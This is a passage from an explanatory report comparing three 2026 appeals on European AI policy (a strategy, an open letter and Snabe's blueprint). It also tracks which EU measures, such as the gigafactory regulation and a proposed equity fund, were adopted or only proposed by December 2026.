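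He could also have arrived at the number without any of these documents. The Commission already wanted to triple Europe's data centre capacity, and tripling a 5% share gives 15%. That is also roughly the EU's share of the world economy, which makes it an obvious target for a region that wants its fair share. The strategy and *Europe 2031* both remain plausible sources, but the agreement between the documents does not make the target more realistic.

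### How the three appeals differ

| | September strategy | October open letter | November blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Begin before the end of 2026 | Before the EU settles its 2028–2034 budget | Create momentum within 12 to 18 months |
| Main demand | Guaranteed access to foreign frontier models | Dedicated money for AI in the budget | Faster use of AI in six sectors |
| View of regulation | Easier permits for data centres, more safety expertise in government | Binding simplification of digital laws | Simpler rules and faster certification |
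| Who must act | The Commission and member states | National leaders and the presidents of the European Council and the Commission | The Commission and industry |

The strategy and the letter disagree most clearly about whose AI Europe should buy. A ministry that followed the strategy would get access to the best foreign model under a contract that protected it from being cut off. The letter's signers would want the same ministry to spend its IT budget with a European provider, even if the product were weaker. Aghion's name is on both documents, but the strategy's contributors did not have to agree with all of it. A ministry could also do both, using a European model for ordinary office work and a foreign one for finding security flaws.

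New EU money would arrive in January 2028 at the earliest, after the shorter version of Snabe's deadline and up to five months before the longer one. His first 12 months of work would therefore have to rely on the current budget, national governments and companies. Because of the strategy's date, a government that wanted to start in 2026 also had to choose measures it could already pay for, such as changing permit rules or hiring a few experts.

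### What the Commission has adopted and what it has only received

Some headlines made the blueprint sound more official than it was. Cuomo's article presents the 15% target as the Commission's plan, although the line below the headline credits the text to Snabe. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) more accurately describes the blueprint as a non-binding roadmap. According to B.T., von der Leyen praised the recommendations and said the Commission would review them and follow up with action. These statements did not commit the EU to the 15% target.

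| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regulation on AI gigafactories | In force since January |
| AI Office's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | In force since August |
| Cloud and AI Development Act, Chips Act 2.0 | Proposed by the Commission in June |
| Quantum Act with a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | Proposed by the Commission in late November |
| Meeting with frontier AI developers | Announced in September |
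| Snabe blueprint | Received by the Commission, which is reviewing it |
| Strategy and open letter | Outside appeals to the Commission and governments |

The two measures in force predate the strategy, so neither can be a response to it. The proposed equity fund would give European technology companies capital in exchange for shares, which would address the letter's complaint that they are short of capital. According to EUbusiness, the Commission presented the fund as a way to close Europe's investment gap in critical technologies. Buying a stake in a European company would not give a hospital access to an American model, however. Parliament and the Council still have to approve the fund.

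The gigafactory tender, the programme closest to the strategy's call for more computing power, slowed down during the autumn, when EuroHPC twice gave bidders more time.
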